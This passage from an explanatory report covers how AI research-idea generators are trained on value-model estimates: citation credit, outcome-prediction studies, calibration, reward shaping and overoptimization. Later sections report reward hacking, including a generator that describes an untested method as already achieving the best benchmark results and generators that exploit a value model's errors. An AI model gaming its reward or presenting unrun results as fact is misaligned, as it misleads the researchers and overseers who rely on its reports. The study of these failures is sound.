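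The measure uses the shortest path, so a passing mention in an introduction counts as much as a citation of work the paper relied on. It also counts a paper as a descendant of work it cites only to refute. It misses ideas that researchers no longer cite because they have become common knowledge, as well as failed attempts that nobody published. The database also recorded references for only 4.9 percent of the papers that dealt only with humans, which are the papers where the paths have to end. Weber treats the result as a lower bound on the time to clinical use.

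Citations also don't show how much a paper relied on each reference. Splitting each paper's credit equally among 30 references would give a paper three citation steps before a discovery 1/27,000 of the credit along each path. This avoids counting one success many times, but it gives the source of the key insight the same share as the reference for a standard piece of software.

In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026), Li and Chen propose a much more detailed record, the Research Progress Graph. It divides a project into eight types of item: research questions, versions of the idea, insights, challenges, literature searches, the literature itself, plans for code and experiments, and results. Arrows show which items led to which, and each arrow is labeled with its place in the order of events and the reasoning behind the step.

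In one of their examples, researchers wanted a model to describe tables in words after training on only a few hundred tables. Their first version combined a part that copied words from the table with a part that composed sentences. The model easily learned to copy from so little data but had trouble learning to compose sentences, so the researchers kept the copying part and replaced the sentence-composing part with a pretrained language model. A paper's reference list would show which earlier methods they combined. The graph also shows that an early result prompted the change, so that result can receive credit for the final idea.

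Li and Chen traced eight projects this way, all in machine learning and language processing. In each, a specific result or paper caused the decisive change, which affected one item. They also compared 35 AI research agents with the graph and found that none kept the change, the evidence for it and the reasoning in one record. Most pass the current version of the idea from round to round and discard the rest.

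Reconstructing such a graph afterward is unreliable, because papers rarely give the order of events and people remember their own reasoning badly. Code versions and experiment logs can confirm when something happened, but nothing can confirm why. Li and Chen therefore recommend recording the graph while the project runs. This would help with honest mistakes, but it would not stop people from listing a colleague's idea as an influence to earn them credit, or from leaving out a rival's.

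The log that Zitnik and coauthors proposed in August 2026 links each result to the hypothesis that produced it. That is enough to reward the hypothesis, but to reward the ideas that led to it, the log would also need to link each hypothesis to those ideas, as the Research Progress Graph does.

Even a complete log would miss some of the sources of an AI generator's ideas. Each agent in the Huxley-Gödel Machine has exactly one parent, which the program records. But a language model that proposes a hypothesis may be drawing on thousands of papers from its training data, which won't appear in any log of its searches and experiments.

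It's also impossible to tell from a log whether an idea was necessary. In computational research, a developer can test this by running the same agents many times with and without access to an idea and comparing what they discover. Doing this for every combination of ideas would supply the values needed for the Shapley formula. Three ideas take eight sets of runs and ten take 1,024, which is expensive but possible when a run costs a few dollars. Nobody can rerun a drug program or a search for a new particle without one of the ideas behind it.

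## Models that estimate an idea's value before it is tested

A learner that can't rerun a research program can still compare a new idea with thousands of older ones whose results are known. A value model for ideas makes this comparison. It takes a description of the idea, usually with the research goal and sometimes with related papers or draft code, and outputs a probability of success, a predicted score or a choice between two ideas.

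Choices are the easiest to train on, since it is often clear which of two ideas did better even when nobody can say how good either one is. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each idea a value v and sets the chance that idea A beats idea B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

If idea A's value is 1 higher than idea B's, A has a 73 percent chance of winning a comparison between them. Adding 10 to every value doesn't change that chance, so the values only compare ideas with each other. They don't show whether the best idea on a list has a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance of working, which an interim estimate must show.

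A value model also learns to predict only what its labels measure, such as which idea did better in an experiment, which paper other researchers cited more, which proposal experts preferred, or which drug received approval.

### Predicting experimental results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a value model for AI research from conference papers. They collected pairs of methods that had been compared on the same benchmarks and labeled each pair by which method won on more of them, excluding ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. The system combines GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 of these pairs, with a program that finds and summarizes related papers. It picked the winner in 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52 percent with the same related papers. An answer counted as correct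 only if the model picked the winner with the ideas presented in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent if the two guesses were independent and 50 percent if they always agreed.

The model could choose correctly because the answer was in its training data. To reduce this risk, every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end. The search program returns only papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas leave out results.

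Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs, at about nine minutes per judgment. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29. If the experts' errors and the system's are independent, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so the system is probably better at this task, but 45 pairs are too few to be sure.

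A model could also score well by following superficial cues. The system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea was the better one, and it held up when the researchers attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. A language model then proposed 289 other possible cues, such as more advanced mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3 percent on pairs where the winner had more of the cue and 68.5 percent on pairs where it had less. A model that followed only the cue would have got all of the second group wrong. The system therefore somewhat favors ideas with such features, though some of the features may be real signs of a better method.

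Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used a different source, the public leaderboards on the website Papers with Code. From these they collected 11,488 pairs of ideas, each labeled by which idea performed better on a particular benchmark. After fine-tuning, a small model with 8 billion parameters picked the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which was not fine-tuned for the task.

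Mule and colleagues protect less well against leaked answers. No idea appears in both the training and the test pairs, and the descriptions omit names, years and results. But they gave both sets a similar spread of publication years, so the model's original training data may have included many of the test papers. The model scored only about 20 percent before fine-tuning, which shows that it couldn't readily use any memory of those papers, though fine-tuning may have made that memory easier to use.

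In a further test on 705 pairs from other fields, all reported in 2024 or later, the fine-tuned model scored 46 percent and the best variant 49 percent. The unfamiliar fields, the later dates and the inclusion of very close pairs could each explain the drop. The best variant scored 67.5 percent on the test set built by Wen and colleagues. It was supposed to explain its choices, but over training its explanations shrank to remarks such as one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

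### From published pairs to raw proposals

An accuracy of 77 percent on published pairs overstates how well a model would sort new proposals. One reason is that these tests exclude the hard cases. Mule and colleagues' main test has no pairs closer than 0.8 standard deviations, and the model scored 71 percent on the closest pairs that remained and about 85 percent on the rest. Another reason is that somebody already got each published method to run and thought the result worth reporting. The authors also wrote the description after finishing the work, when they knew which details mattered. A new proposal may be vague or impractical, and whoever carries it out may have to change it.

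The proposals' success rate also matters, because one idea in every pair wins, while most raw proposals fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals would succeed, and that a value model can pick the better of one good and one bad idea 77 percent of the time. If its scores for good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 proposals it ranks highest will contain about 19 of the 50 good ones. That is nearly four times as many as random selection would find, but about four out of five selected proposals would still fail, and about 31 good ones would go untested. If the model's accuracy on pairs were 64 percent, the top 100 would contain only about 10 good proposals.

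Unlike published ideas, raw proposals include plainly bad ones that are easy to reject, which helps the model. Only a test on unpublished ideas can show which effect is larger. Wen and colleagues tried their system on 33 projects from the execution study described earlier. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 80 percent, so the result is compatible with both no skill and the full 77 percent. Always choosing the baseline would have done equally well if the new idea had lost 21 times.

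*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger test on new ideas. Three language models proposed and ran 288 changes to programs for old data-science competitions. Five models predicted the score after each change from the idea, the current program and the proposed code. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49 percent of the variance in outcomes. The researchers estimated that choosing the idea with its highest predicted score from a long list would yield, on average, about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea on the list.

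Opus 5.5 also predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the ideas. This was easier than it would be if every change were meant to improve the score, because the researchers had asked for half of them to make it worse. The models also had the finished code, and the three strongest did worse without it. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 percent of the variance on one task and 39 percent on another, so a value model that works well on one problem may work poorly on the next.

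Records of similar experiments help models choose which experiments to run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on over 2,600 records of AI experiments that used more than 171,000 hours of GPU time. The best gain the models achieved rose by 15.8 percent when they used records from the same research environment, and by 11.6 percent when they used records from other environments. Few fields outside computing have experiment records like these.

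### Predicting uptake

Citations provide far more labels than experiments do. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, matched by field and date. In each pair, one paper has clearly more citations, and the label records which one. Their value model, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them in writing and predicts which paper has more citations. Training uses group relative policy optimization, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

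The most accurate version of Scientific Judge was right on 82.7 percent of pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. GPT-5.4 got 81.6 percent without special training. On papers from 2025, published after the training period, Scientific Judge scored 83.1 percent. Transfer to new fields was more limited, as training on computer science alone raised accuracy in physics by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 17 points for training on all fields. The gains persisted on pairs linked to the same faculty member, so the model had learned more than which authors are famous.

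A paper's uptake does not show that its findings are true. Researchers cite papers that are useful, fashionable or wrong in an interesting way, and many of the highly cited medical findings described earlier did not hold up. Scientific Judge was trained only on citations but was slightly better at predicting online attention (86.3 percent) than at predicting citations, so it seems to have learned what the community notices.

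The 2025 papers in the test have had less than two years to collect citations, but the most novel papers from 2001 gained their citation advantage only in the fourth year. A model that underrated highly novel papers would therefore score well on this test. The abstracts also describe finished work, often including its results, so the accuracy doesn't show how well the model would judge an idea that nobody has tried. The model's developers have nevertheless used it to train an idea generator.

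Another way to measure uptake is to check whether anyone later works on the idea. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on a topic and asked for five ideas. A second model searched the papers of the following months for a match. With a summary of the literature as input, a small model from the Qwen2.5 series got at least one match 95 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the much stronger GPT-4.1. When the researchers rated the forecasts without knowing the outcomes, they found the small model's ideas broader. They could not determine how much of its lead came from this, but rewarding a generator for matches would clearly encourage vague ideas.

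### Predicting what experts think

Expert ratings are available at once, even for ideas that nobody will test for decades, but experts disagree. For TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgments they were strongly confident about. The final benchmark also requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, so the 77 percent agreement on its 92 pairs applies to clear cases. A value model trained on ordinary first impressions would have much noisier labels.

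Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent on TASTE, the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed at random, the luckiest would also have scored about 60 percent. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent as it reasoned for longer, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time, so luck may not fully explain its score. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

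A much larger set of ratings comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took research problems from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and sent each author five hypotheses about the problem in their own paper. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Language models given the same instructions did poorly. None of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, and most fell in the upper middle of the scale.

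Training on the scientists' ratings helped. Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry method. For biology, the model matched the scientist's preference on 69 percent of pairs for novelty, 67 percent for probability and 62 percent for feasibility. By comparison, they found that two peer reviewers of the same conference papers agree on 61 percent of pairs. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged finished papers, mostly in different fields.

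The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. Some of this preference may be justified, because the scientists had often just tested a similar hypothesis and knew the result. But a value model trained on these ratings will learn the preference whether or not it is justified, and will probably undervalue ideas outside a field's usual range.

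*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested how far such preferences are personal. Two doctoral researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate value model on each researcher's ratings. The models matched their own researcher's preferences on 77 and 80 percent of pairs of ideas, and the other researcher's on about 75 percent. A model trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the two researchers' preferences on only 54 and 46 percent. For these two researchers, most of the taste that the models could learn was shared, and the language model's ratings could not replace their own. Some of the accuracy may come from recognizing style, because five generators of very different strength wrote the ideas.

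### Predicting clinical success

In medicine, genetic evidence is one of the best-known predictors of whether a drug will succeed. Some people inherit variants of a gene that make its protein more or less active. If these people get a disease more or less often than others, that is evidence that a drug acting on the protein could affect the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to go from clinical development to approval as those without it. The advantage is larger when researchers are more confident that they have identified the right gene, but it hardly depends on how strongly the variant affects the disease.

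About 10 percent of clinical programs end in approval. If a tenth of programs had genetic support, and support multiplied the success rate by 2.6, about 22 percent of programs with support would succeed, compared with 9 percent of those without it. That difference would be useful to a company choosing between programs. But nearly four fifths of approved drugs would still come from programs without support, and knowing which programs had it would explain only about 2 percent of the variance in outcomes, so most outcomes could remain unpredictable.

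Timing is the main reason for doubt. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the early analyses covered past programs whether or not genetic evidence had motivated them, so it is unclear how much choosing targets by genetic evidence would raise success rates. A successful drug may also prompt researchers to study the genetics of its target, so the evidence may come after the success it appears to predict. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, addressed this by checking whether the evidence predicts later successes. They found that it did for Mendelian traits, which a single gene determines. The factor of 2.6 was hard for others to check because the data were proprietary, but *ct-validation*, a free software package, now replicates the analysis in a reusable form.

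Language models can use much more information about a trial than its genetics, but so far they forecast poorly. *CT Open* (2026) is a live platform that gives models a trial's design, its eligibility criteria and one of its planned outcome measures, and asks for the probability of success. Using trials that don't have results yet is the surest protection against leaked answers, but the forecasts can't be scored until the results arrive. *DeepImagine* (2026) describes predicting trial outcomes as still notoriously difficult. It starts from a similar past trial and trains the model to predict how the result would change if a single feature were different, such as the dose group or the number of patients. This worked substantially better than training the model to predict outcomes directly.

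### Checking estimates against resolved cases

Interim estimates are calibrated if, for example, 20 percent of the ideas given a 20 percent chance of success do succeed. A model can rank ideas perfectly without being calibrated. It might give every good idea a 3 percent chance and every bad one 2 percent, which would mislead anyone who used those numbers as rewards.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured the two skills separately. They turned results from three large biological datasets into hypotheses, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene. The model received up to 16 related results and estimated the probability that each hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75 percent of the time. Half of the hypotheses were true, but its estimates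 were generally too low, and their Brier score (mean squared error) was no better than if it had answered 50 percent every time.

Training can correct this if the reward encourages honest probabilities. Igoe and colleagues used 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. If the real chance is q, the expected reward is highest when p = q, and exaggerating or hedging lowers it. A smaller model trained this way was much better calibrated than Opus 5, and a variant trained with a similar rule had a Brier score of 0.177, against 0.25 for always guessing 0.5. When the researchers left one of the three fields out of training, calibration carried over to that field, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. Calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every field. Most raw proposals fail, so they would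 need a different correction.

Anyone using the model predictions from Bansal and colleagues' experiments to choose what to run should shrink them rather than enlarge them. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1 unit, the average actual gain is 0.8, and for the other models it is between 0.6 and 0.75. These figures are the share of variance explained divided by the slope of predicted change against actual change, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61. Bansal and colleagues concluded that every model underestimates large changes, because an actual change of 1 unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and less for the others. That pattern doesn't show that the predictions are too small, since any sound forecaster with incomplete information would produce it, being unable to foresee all of the luck behind an extreme result.

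Human experts seem better than models at knowing what they can't predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested both on predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts' accuracy was about 5 percent on the experiments they had rated hardest to predict and about 80 percent on those they had rated easiest. The models' ratings of their own predictions were a poor guide to their accuracy.

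All of these checks use resolved cases. In slow fields these are an unrepresentative sample, because positive results tend to appear sooner than negative ones. The delay model from earlier corrects for this by multiplying each estimate by the share of eventual successes expected to have appeared by now. If the mean delay is 25 years, an estimate of 30 percent implies 5.4 successes per 100 ideas after five years, and an estimate of 20 percent implies 3.6. These counts vary by about 2 by chance, so a hundred ideas followed for five years are not enough to tell the two estimates apart.

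### Estimates should not drift predictably

Another test can start before any verdicts arrive. If a forecaster expects new evidence to raise an estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher. A sound estimate p therefore satisfies

$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t\,] = p_t$$

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. In the enzyme project, the estimate started at 5 percent, and the pilot study raised it to 15 percent if the result looked promising or lowered it to 1 percent if it did not. These estimates are consistent only if 2 pilots in 7 look promising, because (2 × 15 + 5 × 1)/7 = 5. If 40 percent of pilots look promising, the average estimate rises to 6.6 percent, so either the first estimate was too low or the researchers are reading too much into their pilots. The rule also means that temporal-difference errors should average zero once the estimates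 are accurate.

The rule applies to the average across all ideas, so individual estimates may still change a lot. Among ideas with a 30 percent chance of success and a mean delay of 25 years, 5.4 percent succeed within five years, and their estimates rise to 100 percent. The estimate for those still pending falls to 26 percent. The overall average stays at 30 percent, but anyone who looked only at pending ideas would see the estimate fall even though it was sound.

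He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test for language models. They compared a model's belief at the start of its reasoning with its belief at the end, and fitted the line

$$p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, p_{\text{start}}$$

The slope β₁ should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, a question that starts at 80 percent moves, on average, 5 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 30 percent. He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models, on questions that included world events and whether a conference would accept a paper. The models tended to become more confident in their first opinion as they reasoned. Where the answers later became known, larger slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts, so the slope gives some indication of accuracy before the answers are known. A second language model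 inferred the beliefs from the text, which adds noise, but noise in the starting belief lowers the slope, so it can't explain the positive slopes.

A related test is whether an estimate moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a sound forecaster, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. An estimate that goes from 30 to 50 percent and back, twice, has a movement of 0.16 with no fall in uncertainty. This can happen once by chance, but a value model that does it regularly is reacting to noise. Among over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20 percent greater than the fall in uncertainty.

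Igoe and colleagues found much larger overreactions in language models. They used the true answers to judge how far each new result should have moved the estimate, and their starting model's updates were about eight times too large in log-odds. The variant with the best Brier score still overreacted by a factor of more than two. A model that forecasts well at one moment can therefore still change its estimates too much when new results arrive, and temporal-difference credit depends on those changes.

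An estimate can pass the drift tests and still be useless or wrong. A model that rates every idea at 5 percent until its verdict arrives doesn't drift before then, but it doesn't help anyone choose between ideas. A consistent error can also go unnoticed for years. Suppose that the enzyme researchers' estimates are all twice as high as they should be. They start at 10 percent, and the pilot takes them to 30 percent in 2 cases out of 7 and to 2 percent in the other 5. The average is still 10 percent, so the test detects no drift, and the error becomes visible only when the final verdicts come in.

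## Training idea generators on interim estimates

In a field where results take a long time, a developer training an idea generator must rely mostly on a value model's estimates. The generator writes a batch of ideas, the value model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce the kinds of ideas that scored well. An executor then tests a few of the ideas. When the results arrive, the developer uses them to correct the value model and repeats the process.

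In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the whole loop on a problem where results come quickly. Their generator, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, proposes changes to how a small language model is trained. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the value model, uses a set of past experiments to predict how much each change would reduce the small model's error. The generator writes eight proposals for each situation, and training favors those with above-average predicted gains. Three times during training, the team had a coding agent carry out some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the set of past experiments.

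Lin and colleagues estimate that executing every proposal in such a run could take 25,600 experiments and cost over $16 million. They used the value model to score about 24,600 proposals and executed only 200, half of them before training began, for about $40,000. Their executor took hours or days per test, but in a field where tests take decades, the generator would finish training before the first result arrived.

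### An advance on the final reward

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when interim rewards are safe. Give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that measures how promising the state looks. Whenever the learner moves from s to a new state s′, it receives a bonus on top of the true reward:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, no matter how inaccurate the potentials are. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the true reward, can make a worse policy look best in some problems.

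The bonus is safe because it cancels over a full episode. With γ = 1, a project that passes through states s₀ to s_T and earns a true reward R receives

$$R + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = R + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero after the final verdict, the total shaped reward is R − Φ(s₀), the true reward minus the starting potential. The starting potential is the same for every idea as long as the episode starts before the generator chooses one.

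Interim rewards of this kind are offset by a deduction when the verdict arrives. In the enzyme project, with the estimated chances of success as potentials, the bonuses before the confirmatory study equal the temporal-difference errors and add up to 0.40. If the study succeeds, the project earns 1 and loses 0.45, which brings its total to 0.95. If the study fails, the project still loses 0.45 and ends with −0.05. A laboratory that earned a bonus for every rise in the estimate and lost nothing for a fall could collect bonuses indefinitely by running contradictory pilots.

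The value model will change during training, but the guarantee can still hold, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). The bonuses for each idea must still cancel out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives a formula for this case, in which each bonus subtracts the old estimate and adds the new one. Suppose the generator received a bonus of 0.30 for an idea, and a corrected value model rates the idea at 0.12. The generator then loses 0.18 at the correction and the remaining 0.12 at the verdict. If the developer kept only the latest estimate, the generator would lose only 0.12 and wrongly keep the other 0.18.

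### When training stops before the verdict

Suppose a generator can propose idea A, which the value model overrates, or idea B, which it slightly underrates. The potential is zero before the generator proposes an idea.

| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| True chance of success | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Advance when the generator proposes the idea | +0.30 | +0.15 |
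| Average reward at the verdict, minus the repayment | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Average total if training includes the verdict | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total if training stops before the verdict | 0.30 | 0.15 |

When the verdict is included, the generator learns to prefer B even though the estimates favor A. Otherwise, the credit given by the estimates is never taken back, and the generator learns to prefer A.

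*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a simpler example. One action ends the episode with a reward of 0 and another ends it with a reward of 100. If the two end states keep potentials of 1,000 and 10, the totals become 1,000 and 110, so the learner chooses the action with a reward of 0.

Discounting doesn't help much, because the part of the early reward that hasn't been offset shrinks only slowly as the episode gets longer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per year, 95 percent of the reward still hasn't been offset if training stops after one year, and 60 percent if it stops after ten.

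Most idea generators get the value model's score as their whole reward, not as a bonus added to a true reward, and the episode ends as soon as the idea has a score. Bahrpeyma distinguishes replacing the reward in this way from shaping it, and points out that the guarantee for shaping doesn't apply to replacement.

Developers can correct the interim reward earlier, at a milestone that occurs before training ends. If training continues until the results of a pilot study are available, the total reward is the estimate after the pilot minus a constant. The generator then learns to propose ideas that still look good after a pilot, which is harder than proposing ideas that look good on paper. It can still exploit any errors left in the later estimate.

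### Generators trained on predicted citations

Two projects in 2026 trained generators on forecasts of citations, without using any verdicts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, from March, describes the first generator, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. It was trained on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. For each paper, it writes several ideas, and a small version of Scientific Judge, the value model trained on citations, compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the comparisons are consistent, the rewards for a group of four ideas are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the best of four bad ideas gets the same reward as the best of four good ones.

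Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on whether the trained generator or its untrained version had proposed the idea with more potential impact. The larger of two trained generators won 81.5 percent of 200 comparisons, and 83 percent on papers published after the training period. It won 54 percent on average against the three evaluators' own ideas.

Much of this gain probably has little to do with citations. The team also trained a generator using an ordinary language model as the judge, which had not been trained to predict citations. That generator won 73 percent of its comparisons with the untrained version, and 70.5 percent on the later papers. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points respectively, and the smaller gain is only about two standard errors.

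In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (September 2026), Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan also gave their generator a research goal. They sampled about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, had a language model extract each paper's goal and idea, and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year. Papers in the lowest class get fewer than about one citation every three years, and those in the highest get at least 40 a year. The researchers used half of the papers to train a value model to predict the class, and the other half to train the generator. This split makes it harder for the generator to earn rewards with ideas that the value model has memorized.

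The value model picked the exact class 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5, and was within one class 91 percent of the time. The generator's reward rises in equal steps from 0 for the lowest predicted class to 5 for the highest. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to imitate the ideas in real papers and then trained on this reward.

For the evaluation, three language models compared each generated idea with the idea in the real paper and decided whether the generated one was impactful. The results depend heavily on which model did the judging:

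| Evaluator | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the reward-trained generator, which is evidence that training shifted its ideas toward ones that language models rate highly. However, their estimates of how many of its ideas are good differ by a factor of four. The comparison with the real papers also gives the generator an advantage, because a recent language model given a goal from a 2012 paper can propose methods that were invented later.

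Neither project tested any of its ideas. The value models and the evaluators all rate written descriptions, so the ratings would rise whether the generator had learned to generate better ideas or to describe ordinary ones more attractively. In one of Kale and colleagues' examples, the trained generator's description of a new method for detecting faked faces includes the claim that it achieves the best known performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it. The evaluation counted the idea as impactful because it was specific and technically detailed.

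In *TIGER*, Gu and colleagues guard against this in two ways. A language model rewrites each idea in neutral wording before the value model scores it, and a separate penalty applies to ideas that present expected outcomes as established results. Salimi, Hosseini Mohtasham and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, regard reward hacking (raising the score without improving the ideas) as a critical bottleneck in training generators. Their judge, a group of language-model agents, only passes or fails each idea, so a passing idea earns no extra reward for sounding better. Experts rated the resulting ideas above those of competing systems. But a bad idea in neutral wording can still pass, and in the execution study described earlier, expert ratings of proposals were only weakly related to results.

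### Generators whose ideas someone tested

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained generators on proposals reconstructed from 2024 machine-learning papers and scored new proposals by how closely they matched papers from 2025. A coding agent, with some human help, then carried out two of the high-scoring proposals. One raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17 percent, and the other consistently improved results when combining several models into one. Two selected successes can't show how often such proposals work, and the team didn't carry out any proposals from an untrained generator for comparison. They also acknowledge that their score favors mainstream research, since an original idea that nobody pursues matches no later paper.

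The experiment by Lin and colleagues is much stronger evidence. For 60 new situations involving ordinary language models, they ran four proposals from each generator and measured the change in the small models' text-prediction error, in bits per byte. On average, the untrained generator's proposals made the models worse by 0.008, while the trained generator's improved them by 0.017. The share of harmful proposals fell from 70 to 39 percent. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, which was given 300 past experiments to read, improved the models by an average of only 0.006.

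However, the trained generator beat GPT-6 Sol in just 52 percent of those situations, so its higher average comes mainly from large gains in some of them. It won 72 percent of 18 situations with a different type of language model. Lower error in a small model is also a narrow measure of success. The result shows that training on interim estimates can improve real outcomes when the developer keeps checking the estimates, in a field where checking takes fairly few resources.

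### Why the top-scoring idea disappoints

Even an unbiased value model overrates the ideas it ranks first. Suppose the true values of 1,000 ideas follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent and have the same spread. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Half of the variance in scores is error, so the top-scoring idea's true value is only about 2.3 above average.

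Selection is still worthwhile, since a value of 2.3 is far better than that of a random idea. A developer who knows the spread of the errors can also halve every score to get estimates that are right on average. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, but if some estimates are noisier than others, their scores have to be reduced by more, which can change it. An idea with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 is worth about 1, while one with a score of 2.5 and an error variance of 0.5 is worth about 1.7.

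Training against the value model makes the problem worse, because the generator is no longer choosing from a fixed list. It moves toward ideas unlike those that the value model learned from, where errors tend to be larger. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the top idea in 1,000 has an apparent value of 3.24 × √(1 + σ²) and a true value of 3.24/√(1 + σ²):

| Spread of errors, σ | Apparent value of the top idea | True value |
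|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

As the errors grow from 1 to 3, the score of the winning idea more than doubles while its true value falls by more than half. A developer who watched only the scores would think training was going well.

A value model also makes similar errors on similar ideas. If it overrates one technique, a fixed list of 1,000 ideas may contain only a few that use it, but a generator in training can learn to use it every time. Lin and colleagues saw this when they trained a second generator without correcting the value model. The value model predicted gains of 0.7 to 1.25, on the study's own scale, for one change to the training algorithm of one family of models, but the measured result was a loss of 1.46. By step 64 of training, the generator used this change in 79 percent of its proposals for that family, up from 30 percent. In the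 main run, the first round of tests exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8 percent.

The uncorrected value model also became worse at ranking proposals in general. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time, but by step 128 it did so only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The corrected value model was still right 61 percent of the time. A value model's accuracy on published ideas, even at 77 percent, is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward.

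Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or penalizing the generator for moving far from its starting point, as Kale and colleagues do to a small degree. But either measure also keeps the generator from finding good ideas that differ from those it already proposes.

### Ideas that never get a test

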